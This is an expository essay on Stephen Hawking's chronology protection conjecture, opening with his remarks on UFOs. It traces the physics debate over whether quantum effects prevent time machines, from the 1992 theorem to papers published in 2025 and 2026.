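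Some people believe that visitors have already come in UFOs and that governments are hiding them. Hawking said that if so, governments were doing a poor job of getting useful information out of them, and that he generally preferred cock-up to conspiracy as an explanation. If the visitors had come to warn us of some danger, he said, they were being "pretty ineffective". He also pointed out that UFO reports contradict one another, so at least some must be false. Once we accept that mistakes and hallucinations account for some of the reports, he argued, they more probably account for all of them than leave a few genuine visitors.

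## The chronology protection conjecture

Most of these explanations allow that a time machine could work, but Hawking thought it could not. His chronology protection conjecture, published in July 1992, is that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing, in which case nobody can come back from any century. Hawking joked that a "chronology protection agency" seemed to keep the universe "safe for historians". He supported the conjecture with a theorem about classical physics and a less certain argument about quantum physics, as well as the remark about missing tourists.

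### The machines Hawking was answering

In 1988 Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever proposed a time machine made from a wormhole, in which one mouth goes on a fast round trip. The wormhole collapses unless something with negative energy density holds it open. Thorne (1992) explains why in *Closed timelike curves*. Light rays converge as they enter a wormhole and diverge as they leave, and the gravity of ordinary matter cannot spread light in this way.

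J. Richard Gott's 1991 design for a time machine needs no negative energy, which is why Hawking called it "worrying". It uses two infinitely long cosmic strings. The space around each string is like a sheet of paper with a wedge cut out and the edges glued together, so a traveller who crosses the seam takes a short cut and can beat a light ray that passes on the other side of the string. If the strings pass each other fast enough, a traveller who circles both gets back before setting out.

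Hawking asked what would have to be true of any time machine built in a limited region of space, rather than trying to refute these designs one at a time.

### Why the builders need negative energy

A complete description of the whole of space at some moment before construction of a time machine begins determines everything that happens afterwards, up to a boundary called the Cauchy horizon. Beyond the boundary there are closed timelike curves. Something could go round one of these for ever without having existed at the earlier moment, so the description no longer determines what happens.

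The horizon consists of light rays. Hawking calls it "compactly generated" if every ray, followed back in time, enters a bounded region and stays there. The rays then circle inside the region instead of arriving from infinity or from a singularity, where spacetime breaks down. He considered this a fair description of building something, because unpredictable influences from infinity or a singularity would leave the builders unsure of what they would get.

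The theorem also uses the weak energy condition, which is that no observer, however they are moving, ever finds a negative energy density. Under this condition gravity can focus light rays but cannot spread them. Hawking then derives a contradiction:

1. Followed backwards, the horizon's rays crowd into the bounded region, so forwards in time they must spread out somewhere.
2. If gravity only focuses light, rays that are spreading out must have started from a point a finite distance back.
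3. The horizon's rays have no starting point, because they wind round the region without end.

The weak energy condition must therefore fail somewhere on the horizon, so the builders need negative energy. The crowding in the first step depends on space being infinite. In a closed universe, which is finite but has no edge, a compactly generated horizon can form without negative energy, but Hawking showed that no matter or observer could then cross it.

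This rules out a practical version of Gott's machine, since real builders would have only finite loops of string, which obey the condition. Hawking also proved that making a wormhole in a bounded region, without a singularity, produces closed timelike curves. Engineers therefore could not make such a wormhole first and decide later whether to use it for time travel, though they might find an existing one.

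The theorem does not cover every kind of time machine. *Chronology Protection and Non-Naked Singularity* cites a model, of a type named after David Deutsch and David Politzer, that contains closed timelike curves but satisfies the weak energy condition. Such models contain singularities, which Hawking had excluded.

Negative energy is real, however. In the Casimir effect, the gap between two metal plates held very close together has a lower energy density than ordinary empty space, and physicists have also produced negative energy densities in specially prepared "squeezed" light. Nobody knows how to collect enough negative energy to hold open a wormhole, but Hawking did not want his case to depend on that, so he looked for something that would stop the builders even if they had all they wanted.

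### Fluctuations at the horizon

In general, at least one of the horizon's light rays closes up on itself exactly. Thorne calls this ray a fountain, because the others stream out of it. Light that travels round the fountain comes back with more energy each time, multiplied by a factor *e*ʰ, and it completes infinitely many laps before the horizon forms. This looks fatal for the machine, but the light may also spread out. If each lap multiplies the beam's cross-section by *e*ᶠ, the energy density stays finite as long as

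*f* > 2*h*.

The 2 appears because each lap also squeezes the pulse into a shorter time. A wormhole acts as a diverging lens. If its mouths are far enough apart and move slowly, the beam spreads fast enough to meet this condition, and ordinary light would not destroy the machine.

Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and these vacuum fluctuations cause another problem. Close to the horizon, a light ray can almost return to the place and time it left. A fluctuation that follows the ray overlaps with itself and leaves some energy behind. Closer still, fluctuations of higher and higher frequency begin to overlap with themselves, and the energy density grows without limit. Morris, Thorne and Yurtsever had presumed that a wormhole would prevent this, as it does the problem with light, but in 1989 Thorne and the physicist Sung-Won Kim realised that it does not.

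The standard example is Misner space, which the physicist Charles Misner described in 1967. Thorne's version is a bedroom whose left and right walls are the same wall, so that anyone who walks out through the right comes in through the left, while the right wall moves steadily towards the left. In Hawking's notation its geometry is

d*s*² = −d*t*² + *t*² d*x*²,

where *x* repeats after a distance *h*. The distance round this universe is *h* times the size of *t*, and it shrinks to nothing as *t* approaches zero from below. At *t* = 0 a light ray closes on itself, and beyond that there are closed timelike curves.

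Misner space is flat, so physicists can calculate the energy of its fluctuations exactly. It has the form

energy density = *B* / *t*⁴,

where *B* depends on the type of field and its quantum state. Halving the distance *t* to the horizon makes the energy density sixteen times as large. William Hiscock and Deborah Konkowski had calculated in 1982 that *B* is negative for one simple field. Hawking argued that negative energy would push against the warping and tend to stop the horizon from forming, whereas positive energy would produce a singularity that blocked the way. He expected the same fourth-power growth near any compactly generated horizon.

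Hawking was less sure that the growth happens in every quantum state. Ordinary particles cannot cancel it, because no collection of them has a pressure three times its energy density in one direction, as the fluctuations do. He wrote that he was "almost sure" that every state on Misner space gives an infinite energy at the horizon, but had no rigorous proof.

### The dispute with Kim and Thorne

The infinite energy in Hawking's calculation may only mean that the theory doesn't apply there. The calculation treats matter as quantum but spacetime as classical, so it should fail once spacetime has large quantum fluctuations. Physicists expect these fluctuations at about the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Kim and Thorne argued in 1991 that the calculation would fail before the energy became large enough to stop a time machine from forming.

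Let *d* be the size of the machine and *s* the distance a traveller still has to go to reach the horizon, measured along the traveller's own path through spacetime. The traveller finds an energy density that grows as 1/(*d s*³), and by Einstein's equations this disturbs the geometry of spacetime by about

δ = ℓ² / (*d s*).

A disturbance of δ = 1 would change spacetime completely. Kim and Thorne stopped the calculation when *s* reached the Planck length ℓ, which gives δ = ℓ/*d*. For a machine one metre across, δ is about 10⁻³⁵, which is far too small to detect or to stop a traveller.

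Hawking objected that *s* depends on how fast the traveller is moving, and that a cutoff in nature should not differ from one observer to another. He preferred the distance *t*, which is the same for everyone and is roughly √(*d s*). If the calculation holds until *t* reaches the Planck length, then *d s* = ℓ² and δ = 1, which would probably make the horizon impossible to cross. For the one-metre machine, *s* would be about 10⁻⁷⁰ metres at that point. The two sides agreed on the formula, but Hawking trusted it down to values of *s* 35 powers of ten smaller than the other side did.

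Thorne reported in 1992 that Hawking had convinced him that his own estimate was wrong. He then described a way round Hawking's cutoff that uses two wormholes, an arrangement Tom Roman had suggested. Each wormhole spreads the fluctuations, and the second reduces the disturbance by a factor of *b*/2*D*, where *b* is the radius of the mouths and *D* is the distance between the wormholes. If the mouths have a radius of one metre and the wormholes are 500 metres apart, δ is only about 0.001 at Hawking's cutoff. Thorne still suspected that the calculation might remain valid until δ reached 1 in every case, which would rescue the conjecture. But he said only a theory of quantum gravity could settle the question.

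Visser (1992), in *From wormhole to time machine*, rejected both cutoffs because they depend on how fast the mouths are moving relative to each other. He proposed measuring the shortest closed path through the wormhole and back, and abandoning the classical description of spacetime when that path is shorter than the Planck length. For a simple wormhole with its mouths a metre apart, the disturbance is already large when the path is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres long, some 10¹⁷ times the Planck length, which supported Hawking by a wide margin. But Visser admitted that his wormholes were unusually easy to stop from becoming time machines, since they do not spread light and their mouths approach very slowly.

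Ten years later Visser was less confident. In *The quantum physics of chronology protection* (Visser 2002), a talk for Hawking's sixtieth birthday, he extended Roman's idea to a ring of many wormholes. The ring as a whole is close to being a time machine, although no single wormhole in it is, and the disturbance can be made as small as desired however close the ring comes to being one. He concluded that the energy of the fluctuations usually protects chronology, but not always. He said most physicists who had studied the question still believed the conjecture, but "we do not know for certain".

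### Counterexamples and a theorem

The fluctuations do not have to grow. In the mid-1990s Sergei Krasnikov and Sergey Sushkov found quantum states on Misner space, for certain fields, whose energy stays finite all the way to the horizon. Li-Xin Li and Gott, the inventor of the string machine, went further in *A Self-Consistent Vacuum for Misner Space and the Chronology Protection Conjecture*. They found a state of empty space in which the energy is exactly zero everywhere, and argued that this is the right state to use, because Misner space is flat and Einstein's equations allow flat space only if the energy is zero.

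This is a fair criticism of Hawking's main example, but Hiscock points out in *Quantized Fields and Chronology Protection* that the state works for only one value of *h*, 2π. In Thorne's bedroom, the wall would have to approach at 99.9993 per cent of the speed of light, and the light's energy would increase 535-fold on each lap. Hiscock also considered other kinds of field, including self-interacting ones, and concluded that choosing a state of this type does not generally avoid the infinity.

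*Quantum Field Theory on Spacetimes with a Compactly Generated Cauchy Horizon* (Kay, Radzikowski and Wald, 1996) contains the most rigorous result. To find the energy of a quantum field at a point, physicists compare its fluctuations at two nearby points, subtract the part that is the same in any spacetime, and let the points come together. The paper proves that this procedure must fail at certain points of the horizon, called base points. Every neighbourhood of a base point, however small, contains pairs of points that no light ray inside the neighbourhood can connect, but that a ray going round the time machine does connect. The fluctuations at two such points have an infinite correlation that the subtraction does not remove.

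The theorem holds for every physically reasonable starting state of a simple field, including those where the energy is finite up to the horizon. At the base points, the energy is still infinite or undefined. The theorem shows that the theory Hawking used cannot describe what happens at the horizon. It does not show that spacetime changes in a way that stops the machine, because the theory cannot calculate the effect of an undefined energy. Kay and colleagues took the theory's failure at the horizon as support for the conjecture but declined to guess whether a quantum theory of gravity might avoid the problem.

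By 1997 Hawking had given up his original mechanism. In *Models for Chronology Selection*, Cassidy and Hawking wrote that the effect of the energy on spacetime "does not enforce chronology protection". They proposed instead that quantum mechanics leaves no states available for a universe with closed timelike curves. In one of their models, a hot gas in a closed universe rotates faster and faster at constant total energy. As the outermost particles approach the speed of light, the number of possible states falls to zero. A related calculation gives zero for a spacetime about to develop closed timelike curves.

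Li called this replacement "questionable" in *Time Machines Constructed from Anti-de Sitter Space* because the quantity from which Cassidy and Hawking derived it does not become infinite in the zero-energy state. Cassidy and Hawking had shown their result for particular models and judged it "highly likely" to hold in general. This is weaker support than the 1992 theorem gave to the claim about negative energy.

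Better evidence for Hawking's first mechanism came after his death. The usual methods assume the disturbance is small, but it must be large for the conjecture to hold. Emparan and Tomašević (2021), in *Quantum Backreaction on Chronology Horizons*, avoided this limitation with holography, a technique that turns a hard problem about quantum fields into an easier one about gravity with an extra dimension. They calculated the full effect in a version of Misner space with two dimensions of space and one of time. The horizon became a singularity, which cut off the entire region of closed timelike curves. Hawking's mechanism therefore works in their spacetime, though that spacetime has fewer dimensions than ours and a different overall curvature.

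### Work in 2025 and 2026

Physicists are still testing the conjecture in particular spacetimes. The equations for a rotating black hole allow closed timelike curves deep inside it. *Quasi-bound States of Scalar field inside the Dyonic Kerr-Sen Black Hole* (2026) finds that, in one kind of charged black hole, a field entering the region with these curves sets off instabilities that should destroy the region. *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave* (2026) describes a possible exception. If two parameters of a wave in empty space have exactly the right ratio, light gains no energy and does not spread as it goes round the closed ray. Hawking noted in 1992 that his infinity might disappear under these conditions. The paper adds that the conditions do not guarantee that the energy stays finite, and they would no longer hold if the ratio changed even slightly.

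*A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes* (2026) rules out closed timelike curves in one class of spacetimes using only their geometry, with no assumptions about the energy of the matter in them. *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) uses chronology protection as a principle for constructing a new theory of gravity. This may be a useful way to find theories, but a theory designed to forbid time machines is not evidence that nature forbids them.

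Bermudez and Leonhardt (2026), in *Optical time travel*, propose a laboratory analogue. A pulse of light travels along a fibre that an amplifier connects to a loop about 30 centimetres long. If somebody has filled the loop with the right light beforehand, the amplifier sends out a copy of the pulse about a nanosecond before the original arrives, and the light in the loop then cancels the original. With an amplification of ten, the copy would be about 80 per cent faithful. But the amplifier also magnifies vacuum fluctuations, as Hawking's horizon does, and the average number of stray photons in each short section of the pulse would be

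9 × 10ᴸ

after *L* laps of the loop, or 90 after one lap and 900 after two. Bermudez and Leonhardt conclude that perfect time travel is forbidden but imperfect time travel is allowed, provided the machine runs only briefly.

That conclusion applies to their device and is hard to extend to spacetime. Whoever fills the loop must already know the shape of the pulse, so no information arrives from the future. The apparatus also stays in place however noisy the light becomes, whereas Hawking and Thorne disagreed about whether the noise would wreck the time machine.

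### What Hawking had proved

Hawking's 2018 remark that he had shown time travel to be impossible, given general relativity and positive energy density, is too strong if read literally. Gödel's rotating universe obeys general relativity and its matter has positive energy density, yet it is full of closed timelike curves. The 1992 theorem is about making a time machine in a bounded region, without singularities, in an infinite universe that had no closed timelike curves to begin with. Human engineers would have to do this, so the remark is a reasonable summary for a general reader.

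It is also consistent with his view in the same book that we cannot yet rule out travel into the past, because the theorem does not apply if energy density can be negative. No other proof shows that a time machine is impossible in that case. Fluctuations destroy the horizon in some calculations but not in others, and another theorem shows that the calculations must break down at some points on the horizon.

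Proving or disproving the conjecture will require a quantum theory of gravity. *Chronology Protection of Rotating Black Holes in a Viable Lorentz-Violating Gravity* (2025) notes that nobody has a complete one and that the conjecture "remains unproven at present".
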